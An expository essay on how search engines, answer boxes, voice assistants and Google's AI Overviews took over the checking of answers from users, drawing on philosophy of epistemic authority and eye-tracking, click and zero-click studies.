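# How search and assistant interfaces moved the checking of answers from users to systems

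## What it takes to check an answer, and who does it

A search engine takes a user's query and returns web pages, ordered by how relevant it estimates them to be. In the 2000s it usually returned a page of ten links, and users opened some, read them, and made up their own minds. Since about 2012, Google and other companies have changed this in steps. Their search pages began to quote an answer above the links, and later to show one written by an AI model. The newest assistants also act on the answer, for instance by placing an order. At each step the system took over work that users had done themselves, including checking.

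Checking, or verification, means any act that could reveal an answer to be wrong, such as opening a source, comparing sources or testing the result. People who hand checking over to a system may get better answers in less time. They may also lose some of their oversight capacity: the skill, independent sources, access and time they need to find and correct the system's errors. Which of these happens depends a good deal on how carefully they checked answers before. Leaving the checking to someone else is not usually a mistake, and people who used the older search pages with ten links did not check everything carefully, so we can't assume that every transfer is a loss.

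### When taking someone's word is reasonable

A person or system has epistemic authority when others accept its word without checking it themselves. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is the classic philosophical defence of relying on such authority. Hardwig begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

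Hardwig's argument concerns a layperson, B, and an expert, A. B has not done the research behind a claim, may lack the talent to do it, and may not follow A's reasons. Hardwig holds that B's belief can still be rational if B has good grounds for thinking that A did the necessary work. Otherwise, he points out, we would have to conclude that people's beliefs become less rational as their culture learns more, since each person then holds a smaller share of the evidence. He also thinks that people who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder, less tested beliefs. A patient who suspects that her doctor is incompetent would generally need a doctor's knowledge to find out, or would have to rely on other physicians.

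Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. But Hardwig thinks a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. When experts disagree, he thinks she should suspend belief if she can.

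Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons on a matter rather than adding to them, a view from her earlier book that she summarises in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). She calls this pre-emption and considers it justified when the person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out themselves. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense, according to the review of *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A search engine could therefore qualify too.

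*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticises pre-emption, arguing that replacing all of one's earlier reasons leads to problematic results. If a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient ought to stop trusting her. But if he had set aside everything else he knew about pills, he would have no grounds to object. Even someone who is right to defer seems to need to keep some judgement of his own.

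How much a layperson can do with that judgement is the subject of Goldman (2001), in *Experts*. Alvin Goldman takes the awkward case in which two apparent experts disagree and a novice must choose between them. He finds five kinds of evidence that she might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each
- what third parties think of their expertise, including their formal credentials
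- their interests and biases
- their track records

None of these kinds of evidence is easy to use. A novice often cannot tell whether the technical statements in an argument are true. She may notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not, which is some evidence of greater expertise, but a quick, polished reply may only show good coaching. Counting how many people agree can also mislead, because people who simply repeat a guru's opinion, or a rumour they all heard from the same source, add no evidence that it is true. Still, a novice can gather a fair amount of this evidence if she can see who is making the claim and who else has looked into it.

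### Seven tasks behind one question

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has had a sore back for several days. She wants to know whether she can also take paracetamol (acetaminophen), so she types the names of both drugs into a search engine and gets a plain page of ten links. Each link has a title, a web address and a snippet, which is a line or two that the engine picked from the page to match her words.

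Getting from the question to a safe outcome involves seven tasks.

| Task | In this example | Who does it with ten links |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Finding pages worth opening among all those that mention the two drugs | Mostly the engine, which narrows the web to ten pages and orders them; the user picks among the ten |
| Reading them | Opening a page and finding the passage on the combination | The user, with a little help from the snippet |
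| Comparing them | Seeing whether different pages give the same advice | The user |
| Judging the answer | Working out which advice to believe and whether it fits her dose and her health | The user |
| Deciding | Settling whether to take the tablets or ring a pharmacist first | The user |
| Acting | Taking the tablets, or leaving them in the cupboard | The user |
| Noticing errors afterwards | Spotting unusual bruising and connecting it with the tablets | The user, perhaps with her doctor |

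The search engine has already selected and ordered the pages by the time she sees the results. She will never see the pages it left out, and she will probably pay most attention to the ones it put first. The Cornell Daily Sun (2007) described Google's ranking as a kind of vote, in which a link from one site to another pushed the second site up the list. Such a vote doesn't measure medical accuracy, and Geri Gay, a communication professor at Cornell University, warned in the same article that a popular site is not necessarily a credible one.

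The checking left to the user can matter a great deal. If the first page gives a plain yes and the fourth adds that a week of regular doses can strengthen the effect of warfarin, a reader who stops at the first page gets a nearly right answer that omits the one condition that applies to her. Comparing the pages would have caught the omission, and judging the first page might have, if she had asked whether a general answer covered several days of tablets. If both checks fail, she can only notice the error afterwards. She may notice bruises, but an error such as a wrong date for a battle may never come to light.

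She could also skip most of this and ring the pharmacist, who would choose, read, compare and judge for her. On Hardwig's view, this would usually be more rational, which seems right. The pharmacist can ask how many tablets she plans to take and what else she is taking. She can't have that conversation with a ranked list, so trusting a ranking and trusting a pharmacist need separate justifications, even when both are reasonable.

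### How carefully people used the ten links

The best-known experiment on how people checked search results suggests that they often relied on the search engine's ranking, though a page of ten links let them judge for themselves. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked the eye movements of college students as they searched, and found that the students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the snippets there were less relevant.

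*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gives an earlier, detailed account of what appears to be the same experiment. The researchers gave 22 students ten questions each to answer with Google. Half the questions asked for a particular website, such as the route map of Greyhound buses, and half for a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. Software between the students' browser and Google altered the results. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse, with the tenth result first. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything.

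Thorsten Joachims told The Cornell Daily Sun that the first link still got the most clicks in both altered versions. On the reversed page, the students spent an average of 10.9 seconds looking over the snippets, against 6.5 seconds in the normal order, and the average position of the links they clicked moved down from 2.66 to 4.03. Pan and colleagues report that even with this extra care, the students succeeded less often than usual. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) similarly reports that people searched for longer and found the right result less often when it was low on the page.

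Higher-ranked results tend to be more relevant, so a preference for the top link could be good judgement. The swapped pages help to separate the effects of position and relevance. Joachims and colleagues had other people judge which of the top two snippets was more relevant. When the judges preferred the first, students clicked only the first 15 times and only the second once. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked only the first 10 times and only the second 7 times. If relevance had been the only influence, students would have favoured the second link about as strongly when it was judged more relevant. This imbalance shows that trust in the ranking played a part, but the counts are too small to show how large a part, and the team got usable eye recordings from just 16 students, all at one university.

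On the normal pages, the judges preferred Google's first result to its second 36 times and the second to the first 20 times, with 29 ties. Anyone in a hurry who followed Google's order would have done reasonably well, and by Zagzebski's test was probably entitled to trust it. But the students kept much of their trust after the researchers had removed the reason for it.

People also did little comparing before they chose. In an earlier phase of Joachims and colleagues' eye-tracking study, with normal results and 29 usable recordings, students had looked at the second snippet 57 percent of the time before clicking the top link, the third 30 percent, and the fifth less than 9 percent. Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010) found that young adults judged online material partly by how they had reached it, and treated the search engine itself as a gatekeeper.

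In April 2016, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany, as reported in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Position again had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had by far the larger effect on what they clicked. On the reversed pages, about half of the students reached the last link, which Google had originally ranked first.

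There are several possible reasons for this more encouraging result. People may have become better at searching in the intervening decade. Most of the participants were also studying library and information management or a related subject, and the researchers suspect that courses on web searching made a difference. The method also differed, in that each participant rated the relevance of the snippets after finishing a task. The researchers regard this as an improvement on using outside judges, but participants could have rated a snippet highly because they had just clicked it.

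These experiments mostly measured how people choose sources. A student who clicked the most relevant link and read out the first answer on the page would have counted as a success, whether or not she compared it with anything. So the studies cannot show how often people verified what they read. They do show that, before answer boxes and AI, users did not routinely weigh all ten results.

### Habit, opportunity and ability

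People may check answers less because they lack the habit, the opportunity or the ability. Habit is whether a person checks without being prompted. Opportunity depends on whether she has links to open, authors she can identify, a second account to compare, and enough time to check. Ability is whether she can tell a sound source from a poor one once she has opened them.

A user can lack the opportunity, the ability or the habit of checking while still having the other two. The woman with the sore back might open only the first of ten links on her screen, in which case she has the opportunity and perhaps the ability, but not the habit. If a voice assistant reads her a single answer without naming a source, she may be as suspicious as ever but have nothing to open. Or she may read two pages that disagree and be unable to work out which applies to her dose.

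When the results were reversed in the Cornell experiment, the students still had the same ten links, so their opportunity to check had hardly changed. Their habit changed within a single session, since they looked for longer once the results seemed poor, but they still did worse. Prompting people to be careful does not seem to guarantee that they will find the right page.

Opportunity is the part that companies control most directly, because they design the page. Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, argues that the ordinary web link let people trace a claim back to a source they could identify, as well as taking them from page to page. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, worry that AI systems may combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in one interface, which would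 give people fewer occasions to find out how far to trust it. Both papers make conceptual arguments and do not measure what users do. Their point about design is still plausible, and it offers some hope, because a company that has removed a link can restore it in the next update. If people lose the ability to check through lack of practice, that will probably take longer to recover.

The distinction also affects how to interpret the number of clicks, the most common statistic about search. A user who opens no result may have lost the habit of checking, may have had no useful link to open, or may have known enough to see that the answer on the results page was correct.

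## Answer boxes and the growth of searches without a click

In 2012, Google introduced the Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things drawn from sources such as Wikipedia, Freebase and the CIA World Factbook, and began to show facts from it on the results page. A search for a well-known person now brought up a knowledge panel, a box with a photograph and a short biography, and a search for the date of Mother's Day brought up the date.

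For facts like these, Google took over choosing a source and reading it. Users gave up little other checking, because few people would compare several pages to confirm the date of Mother's Day. Even The Outline's *Google's featured snippets are worse than fake news*, which attacks Google's quick answers, describes the ones from the Knowledge Graph as very reliable. But these answers were sometimes wrong. In 2018, a panel about California Republicans listed Nazism first under ideology, as Epstein, Lee and colleagues recount in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022).

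Users could also be unaware of who had supplied a fact. *Google the Gatekeeper* (Gleason, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which McMahon, Johnson and Hecht removed Wikipedia-based boxes from people's results. The rate of visits to Wikipedia rose from 11.1 to 20.5 percent. People who saw the boxes tended to credit the facts to Google. Goldman's novice has to know who a source is before looking into its interests and track record.

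But the panels could also help with checking. In *Investigating the Effects of Google's Search Engine Result Page*, Lurie and Mustafaraj (2018) asked 30 people aged 18 to 22 to look up three unfamiliar news sites on Google and judge whether to trust them, much as professional fact-checkers do. The participants found the panels useful, especially when a panel listed a newspaper's awards. But Google named the wrong parent company for a site called The Christian Times, without giving a source, and the results mixed the site up with a defunct fake news site of a similar name. Some panels had also carried fact-checkers' verdicts on a site's claims for about two months, but Google had removed these by February 2018.

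### Quoting a single page

A database of facts is of little use for most questions that begin with "how" or "why". In January 2014, Google added featured snippets, passages copied from one web page and shown as the answer above the search results. Search Engine Land's *This day in search marketing history* dates the first report of them to 28 January, when Google said only that it was always experimenting with different types of answers.

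Google's software picks the passage automatically from pages that already rank well. The search marketing firm Moz found that most snippets came from pages that would otherwise have ranked in the top three, according to Near Media's *EYWTKA Snippets, Stuck with Google, Chat vs. SMS Response Times*. The format suited phones, where ten links are awkward to work through, and people seem to have wanted it. Eric Enge, who ran the marketing agency Stone Temple, told The Outline that the feature people most wanted in one of the agency's surveys was a direct answer without having to visit another site or app.

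If the woman taking warfarin had searched a few years later, she might have found a sentence about paracetamol in a box at the top of the page. Google would have chosen one page out of ten and found the passage for her. She would still have had the other links, and she would still have had to judge the answer and decide what to do.

It is less clear who compared the pages. Comparison partly lapsed, because the answer box made it seem unnecessary to users and Google's software did it badly. In a 2018 blog post, Google admitted that searches asking whether reptiles are good pets and whether they are bad pets produced contradictory snippets. Its systems sometimes favoured pages that closely matched the wording of the question, so users got support for whichever view they had typed. Google also took some account of how many pages agreed, but this could mislead it too. When people asked how the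 Romans told the time at night, Google suggested sundials, because more pages discussed Roman sundials than Roman timekeeping at night. The page it quoted went on to explain that the Romans used water clocks after dark.

### The Ku Klux Klan snippet and other failures

Some early snippets were much worse. In 2015, people who asked Google what happened to the dinosaurs got a passage from a fundamentalist Christian page about people using dinosaurs to indoctrinate children into believing that the earth is millions of years old. After users pointed this out, a passage from the University of Illinois Extension replaced it, but Google did not comment.

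The Outline reported that the Ku Klux Klan snippet came to light during a lecture on the Klan by the historian Peter Shulman. A student asked whether President Warren Harding had been a member, and Shulman thought it unlikely, because Harding had favoured anti-lynching legislation. Another student checked his phone and announced that Harding and four other presidents had been members, as stated in a box at the top of Google's results. According to Shulman, no president ever belonged to the Klan. The text in the box came from a Nigerian news site, which had taken it from another site. The text cited only a Christian nationalist writer and the Klan's own website.

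The student could have opened the article with one tap, and its sources would have revealed the problem. He probably had the ability to check the answer, but nothing in the box suggested that he needed to look further. Shulman doubted the answer because he already knew the subject.

Google often corrected individual snippets after public complaints. It removed the one for "are women evil?" after a Guardian article, and changed a bad answer about a Californian gun control bill within hours of a blog post by Ev Williams, a co-founder of the publishing platform Medium. Each snippet also had a feedback link. Google therefore still relied on users to notice errors, while giving them less reason to open the pages where the errors would show.

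Google described a broader fix in its 2018 post. It wrote that it had not given enough weight to a page's authority when the query was rare or fringe. It gave its paid search raters more detailed examples of hoaxes and unsupported conspiracy theories. It said this helped its systems recognise when results were prone to poor material, in which case it might show no snippet.

In the same post, Google defended the format, arguing that snippets "aren't meant as a sole source of information" since the regular listings still appear below them. It also said that snippets send traffic to the pages they quote. As evidence, it noted that publishers share tips on how to get one, but it gave no traffic figures. Google also cited a 2017 test by Stone Temple, which found 97.4 percent of snippets and related answers accurate.

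If that figure is roughly right, people who accepted a snippet on an ordinary question were being sensible, and would probably pass Zagzebski's test for trusting an authority. That average would not have helped Shulman's student, because the errors Google admitted to were concentrated in unusual questions, and the box looked the same for those as for ordinary ones.

### One spoken answer

Voice assistants removed the list of results. A person who asks a speaker how many calories are in an orange doesn't want to hear ten web addresses, so the assistant has to choose one answer. Near Media reports that most of the Google Assistant's answers came from featured snippets. Epstein and colleagues write that Apple's Siri also drew on Google, while Microsoft's Cortana used Bing and Amazon's Alexa used crowdsourced answers. They give error rates from about 13 percent for the Google Assistant to 48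 percent for Cortana, though these vary between studies.

Spoken answers are convenient for people who are cooking or driving, or who can't easily use a screen. The system chooses the sources, reads them and does any comparing. The user still judges the answer, but with much less information. Google had its speakers name the source page aloud and put a link in the Google Home app, so a listener who doubted an answer could find her phone and open the page. Errors are also harder to notice afterwards. In 2018, when a reporter asked Alexa about the trails behind aircraft, it repeated a conspiracy theory about secret government spraying. He wrote about it, but as Epstein and colleagues point out, a spoken answer normally leaves no record to examine.

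### What a single answer does to people's beliefs

Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, tested how much one snippet can change people's answers to medical questions. They asked 96 people in the United Kingdom about the effectiveness of four treatments, including melatonin for jet lag and traction for low back pain. They took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which bring together the clinical evidence on a treatment.

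For each treatment, participants gave an answer, looked at a page of results, rated each result's credibility, and answered again. One of their four pages had ten ordinary results. The other three had a snippet above nine ordinary results, and the snippet was correct, incorrect, or opposed to the participant's first answer. On every page, half the results came from documents with the right answer.

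| Results page | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary results | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Incorrect snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| Snippet opposed to the first answer | 60.4% | 54.2% |

Participants became more confident after seeing any of the pages, including the one with the incorrect snippet. They also rated incorrect snippets as more credible than correct ones, but the wording of the passages may explain this, since the team used only eight.

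The paper's significance tests appear to overstate the strength of the evidence, because they seem to count each person's answer ten times, once for every result on the page. Incorrect snippets still led to a net loss of 29 right answers among 96 people, which is hard to attribute to chance. The net gain of 14 from correct snippets could more easily be due to chance. A more serious limitation is that participants could not open any of the results, so the experiment shows what people believe if they stop at the results page, but not how many would choose to stop there.

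Taken at face value, these numbers also support the use of snippets. A correct snippet added 14.6 percentage points and an incorrect one took away 30.2, so snippets would need to be right only about two times in three to do more good than harm. Stone Temple's figure of 97.4 percent is far above that. But the researchers chose questions that most people were unsure about, and Google's accuracy on such questions may well have been lower. Ten ordinary results did not improve people's answers.

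Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) ran a preregistered follow-up on questions with no agreed answer. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* reports on 182 people without strong views on their assigned topic: school uniforms, intellectual property, or whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw a snippet that argued for or against, above results that alternated between the two sides. Unlike in the earlier study, participants could open the links.

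Participants' attitudes shifted towards the snippet they saw, by an average of 0.55 points on a seven-point scale when it was favourable and 0.28 points when it was unfavourable. Only 17.58 percent of participants clicked on anything, and about half of the clicks went to the page the snippet came from. Of 99 people who had not already used the snippet's type of argument (economic or moral, for instance), 32 used it afterwards. The chance rate used for comparison, one in seven, assumes that all seven types of argument come equally easily to people, which is probably untrue.

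Participants' comments suggest that many had thought about what they read. One doubted that the snippet came from a reputable source, and others described arguments that were new to them. Only 14 percent of participants who saw a snippet that argued against their leaning changed sides. The snippet was always the top result, and the study did not test a page without one, so some of its influence may have come from users' ordinary trust in the first result, which Joachims and colleagues had found in 2005.

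Epstein and colleagues report larger effects, in conditions that made people easier to sway. In three experiments, 1,736 Americans chose between candidates for prime minister of Australia, about whom they knew almost nothing. In one experiment, participants could browse neutral search results, and some also saw a box above the results that declared one candidate the better. The number of people who chose the favoured candidate rose by 38.6 percent. This is a relative increase, so if half had preferred that candidate at the start, it would mean about 19 more people in every hundred. In another experiment, the search results were already biased, and adding a box with the same bias caused no significant further shift.

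To test spoken answers, the team built an imitation of Alexa. Participants chose a question from a list and heard one reply, for example that a candidate wanted closer ties with the United States while his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. A single reply raised support for the favoured candidate by 43.8 percent, and six replies raised it by 65.8 percent. It is reasonable to change a vote after learning a candidate's policies, but the researchers had given other participants nearly the same replies with the names swapped, and participants could not find out which version was true. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when people cannot check an answer than of whether they would bother to check.

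### How much answer boxes reduce clicking

Gleason and colleagues studied everyday searches. Between April and December 2020, 1,756 people let a browser extension record their Google results and what they opened next, which yielded 477,485 results pages after cleaning. The researchers could not assign boxes at random, so they compared pairs of very similar queries where one page had a box at the top and the other began with an ordinary link. They then adjusted for remaining differences, such as the topics on the page.

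Featured snippets reduced the share of searches that led to a click by 6.5 percentage points. Direct answers, which include facts, dictionary definitions and sports scores, reduced it by 12.1 points. Knowledge panels had no clear effect. People also stayed on the results page 3.7 seconds longer with a snippet and 10.9 seconds longer with a direct answer, which suggests they were reading the box.

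Before matching, pages with direct answers had a click rate 37 points lower than pages without them. Much of that gap probably came from the kinds of question people asked, because someone who wants a definition or a score often has no need to click. However, the matched pairs are a small part of the data, with only 345 for direct answers, and the study covered computers but not phones.

Google's claim that snippets drive traffic could still be true for the page quoted in the answer box. In a 2017 study cited by Epstein and colleagues, the first search result received 26.0 percent of clicks when no snippet appeared and 19.6 percent when one did. A publisher might gain from being quoted while the pages below, which a user would need for a comparison, lose readers.

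### Counting searches without a click

In a zero-click search, the user opens none of the results. The best-known estimates come from Rand Fishkin, co-founder of SparkToro, a company that sells audience research software. He relies on clickstream panels, large groups of devices whose browsing a data company records. Search Engine Land's *49% of all Google searches are no-click, study finds* covered his early figures for 2019. That August, SparkToro (2019) reported that the share had passed half in June. Several updates followed, up to SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026).

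| Period | Share without a click | Coverage | Data supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2016 | about 44% | US browsers, no iPhones | Jumpshot |
| January to March 2019 | 49.0% | US browsers, no iPhones | Jumpshot |
| June 2019 | 50.3% | US browsers, no iPhones | Jumpshot |
| All of 2020 | 64.8% | Worldwide, iPhones included | Similarweb |
| October to December 2020 | 68.3% | US | Similarweb |
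| 2024 | 58.5% | US | Datos |
| January to April 2026 | 68.0% | US browsers, no Google app | Similarweb |

The table seems to show a steep rise, a fall of ten points, and another steep rise, with breaks that coincide with changes of data supplier. Jumpshot closed, and its replacement covered different people on different devices. SparkToro's *In 2020, Two Thirds of Google Searches Ended Without a Click* (2021) warned readers about this, and Fortune (2021) added a similar caution to its own report. In 2026, Fishkin described his ten-year chart as "a bit of apples and oranges".

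Similarweb is the only supplier with US figures for both late 2020 and early 2026, and its share of searches without a click was almost the same at both dates. The series therefore can't establish a steady climb from 44 to 68 percent. Similarweb may have changed its panel and methods over those five years, however, so its figures don't prove that nothing changed in between. The Jumpshot figures, which came from one panel, are better evidence of a rise between 2016 and 2019. Most of that rise was on phones, while behaviour on desktop computers changed little.

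The share of searches that end without a click depends on the mix of devices. In 2020, it was 77.2 percent on phones and about 46.5 percent on computers. For 2026, Fishkin assumed that two thirds of searches were on phones. Applying that assumption to the worldwide figures for 2020 would raise that year's share from 64.8 to about 67 percent, with no change in how people searched.

The sources also disagree on the baseline for 2024. The 2026 post gives it as 60.45 percent, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Zero Click Study Now At 58.5% In 2024* (2024) gives 58.5, citing SparkToro's *2024 Zero-Click Search Study* (2024). The lower number fits the rest of the 2026 post, in which clicks fell by 9.51 points, or 22.9 percent, which implies that 41.5 percent of searches led to a click in 2024. Zero-click searches would then have risen by about 9.5 points, not the 7.5 that the post reports.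 Fishkin attributes the increase largely to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google had by then added to its results pages.

Definitions make these figures as hard to interpret as panels do. SparkToro's 2019 count of zero-click searches included those that ended because the user was frustrated or interrupted. It also included those where the user tapped a phone number or opened the Maps app, since Jumpshot could not follow people out of the browser. Clicks through to YouTube or another Google site counted as clicks. People who repeat the figures often blur these distinctions. For example, UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes the 2026 result as the share of searches that end with a click on "a blue link", but the remaining 32 percent also includes clicks on advertisements and Google's own sites.

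Google responded in 2021 that the zero-click claim rested on "flawed methodology", and that it had sent more traffic to the open web every year. A writer at Search Engine Land, who considered the earlier studies misleading at best, noted that total clicks could grow even if a smaller share of searches led to a click. Search Engine Journal makes a similar point about Google's later claims that click volumes are stable, and adds that Google hasn't published the data that would settle the question. Fishkin also has an interest in the outcome, since he is publishing a book on marketing without clicks.

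### What a missing click can mean

Even a perfect count of zero-click searches would not show how many answers went unchecked. In the 2024 figures, 21.4 percent of all searches led straight to another Google search, which is more than a third of the searches SparkToro counted as zero-click. Some users were rewording a failed query, and others may have been looking for a second opinion. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of searches followed by another search rose by 7.2 percentage points. If the two panels are comparable on this, such searches account for about three quarters of the growth in zero-click searches.

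Other users stop because they have what they need, which is known as good abandonment. In a 2012 study that Gleason and colleagues cite, people were satisfied with 38 percent of the searches they abandoned. A satisfied user may still have the wrong answer, but some of these people will have compared the snippets on the page or recognised an answer they half remembered. The woman with the sore back might read the box, close the browser and ring her pharmacist. SparkToro's method would record this as a search without a click, even though she had made the best check available to her.

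The method might also record no click for someone who read the results for a while before choosing a link. For phones, the 2026 study treated a search as over after ten seconds of inactivity, because later activity looked like a new task. On computers in 2020, half of the results-page visits that Gleason and colleagues recorded lasted longer than 11.7 seconds.

Clicks are weak evidence that people check answers. Many come from people who typed a site's name to get there, and others from people who opened the top result and looked no further.

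## AI-written summaries above the links, and what they did to clicks

An AI Overview is a short answer that Google's software writes in response to a search and shows on the ordinary results page, usually above the links. Google launched the feature in May 2024. Unlike a featured snippet, an overview draws on several pages and puts the material into new words. Google's system thus took over most of the reading and comparing from users.

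### How the system produces an overview

According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the system shows an overview when it estimates that one would add something to the ordinary results and has high confidence in the overview's quality. Google tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news.

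Google does not publish its exact criteria for showing AI Overviews. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) looked for patterns in 55,393 trending searches they sent to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Overviews appeared for 64.7 percent of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5 percent of the rest. By topic, the rate was 7.5 percent for politics, 26.6 percent for health, and 46.1 percent for hobbies and leisure.

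If the system produces an overview, an AI model first turns the user's query into several related ones, a technique called query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Google's ranking systems then fetch pages for each query. This is probably one reason overviews often cite pages that the user's own search did not bring up. In Xu and colleagues' sample, nearly 30 percent of the cited websites were missing from the first page of results.

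A version of Gemini, Google's AI model, then writes the answer from the pages it retrieved. In early 2025 the typical answer was 67 words long and the longest was 369, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025).

Finally, the system adds links to pages that are supposed to support the text, though they may not. Xu and colleagues counted a median of eight links per overview, but users do not necessarily see them all. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that in April 2025 a computer screen showed at most three sources until the user asked for more, and a phone might show none.

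| Task | With a featured snippet | With an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Google picks one page to quote; the user can pick others from the links | Google picks several pages, some of which are not among the links |
| Reading them | Google finds the passage | Google's model reads the pages and summarises them |
| Comparing them | Often nobody | Google's model, as it writes |
| Judging the answer | The user | The user, after the model has settled which advice to include |
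| Deciding, acting and noticing errors afterwards | The user | The user |

The woman who takes warfarin would probably have got an overview if she had typed a full question. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 34 of the 35 searches that began with "can" produced one, compared with 3.4 percent of two-word searches. Few of those searches were about health, so these figures are only a rough guide to her chances.

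A good overview might serve her better than ten links, because the model may use more than the page with the plain yes and include the warning about regular doses. But if the model leaves the warning out, she will find the omission harder to notice. Someone who doubts a snippet can open the page and find the same sentence in context, but a sentence in an overview may not appear on any page, so she might have to open several sources and work out what each one contributed. A row of links also doesn't show whether the pages reached their advice independently, which Goldman's novice would want to know before counting them as agreement.

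A system may also do the comparison badly. In its 2025 explainer, Google warns that AI Mode, its conversational search, may respond differently depending on whether people ask why an iguana is a good pet or why it isn't, much as its snippets did with questions about reptiles.

Google still expects users to do some checking. Its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises users to check important information in more than one place. Users cannot turn overviews off, but after a search they can select a "Web" filter that shows only text links. They have to know about the filter and select it each time.

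### From an opt-in trial to the default page

Google first tried AI-written answers in 2023, in an opt-in experiment called the Search Generative Experience. Critics complained that the answers lacked links. In August of that year, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative Experience Tests Links In AI-Generated Answers* (2023) reported that Google was testing several kinds of link inside the text. Google then added arrows beside parts of an answer, which opened a list of the pages behind that part. It released the arrows first in the United States and planned to extend them to Japan and India, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Search Generative Experience officially rolls out links to webpages within answers*. Public pressure had therefore made answers somewhat easier to check again before most people had seen an AI-written answer on Google.

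The launch in May 2024 went badly at first. Within days, people were sharing overviews that recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce, based on an old Reddit joke, and eating a small rock every day, based on an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion. The system had found real pages but treated their jokes as advice. Google calls a topic with little good information on the web a "data void", often the result of an uncommon or nonsensical search. Its 2025 explainer describes changes meant to stop overviews from appearing for such searches and to keep satire out of the overviews that do appear.

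Almost anyone could tell these answers were wrong without opening a source, which helps explain why Google heard about them so quickly. A missing drug warning would be much less likely to become a joke on social media.

Overviews were rare at first. The marketing software company Semrush found them on fewer than 0.5 percent of results pages, according to Digiday's *Why publishers fear traffic, ad declines from Google's AI-generated search results*. Overviews then spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025, according to Xu and colleagues. Google reported over a billion users in March 2025 and over two billion by that July.

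It is harder to say how often the average searcher sees an AI overview. Pew found overviews for 18 percent of a US panel's searches in March 2025. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, found them for about 42 percent of searches in January and February 2026, while Xu and colleagues found them for 13.7 percent a few weeks later. These figures don't form a trend, because the searches were so different. Agarwal and Sen recorded what paid volunteers searched for on their computers. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, just over half of which were about sport. For searches phrased as questions, Pew and Xu and colleagues found similar rates, 60 percent and 64.7 percent.

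### What people do when a summary appears

The 900 adults in Pew's study belonged to a panel recruited by postal address to represent the US population. They had installed software that recorded the pages they visited, and the researchers analysed the records for March 2025. These contained 91,121 visits to Google results pages and 68,879 different searches. About 58 percent of the participants made at least one search that produced an AI summary.

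The browsing records gave the address of each results page but not its contents, so the researchers ran every search again in April and saved the results. They then worked out what each participant had done from the next page that person visited.

| What the person did next | Summary on the page | No summary |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Opened a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
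| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining visits, about two thirds of the total, people searched Google again or went to a site not among the links.

Google may have shown a summary in March and not in April, or the other way round, so Pew may have put some searches in the wrong group. If these errors were random, they would have made the two groups look more alike, and the true difference would be larger than the one Pew measured. The ordinary results could also have changed, and Pew would not have counted a click on a link that had disappeared by April. This may be one reason Pew's click rates are so much lower than SparkToro's, though SparkToro also defined a click more broadly. Pew's comparison between pages with and without summaries is therefore more reliable than either percentage alone.

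The 1 percent figure for cited sources may also be too low or too high. Pew recorded only the first three links in each summary, so it missed clicks on any others. But it counted a visit to a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as a click on the summary. "Ending the session" meant leaving the browser for at least five seconds, which would include a person who closed it to call a pharmacist.

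Questions and long searches are more likely to bring up a summary, and people may click less after such searches even without one. To allow for this, Chapekis and colleagues at Pew fitted a statistical model to all 91,121 visits. They controlled for the length of each search, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and differences in how often people click.

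In this model, a summary lowered the log-odds of a click by 0.68, roughly halving the odds. That turns a 15 percent chance into about 8 percent, so the controls barely changed the original gap. The odds of ending the session were about 61 percent higher with a summary. These numbers apply to short keyword searches. The association with clicking was weaker for longer searches, and the association with ending the session largely disappeared for searches that began with a question word.

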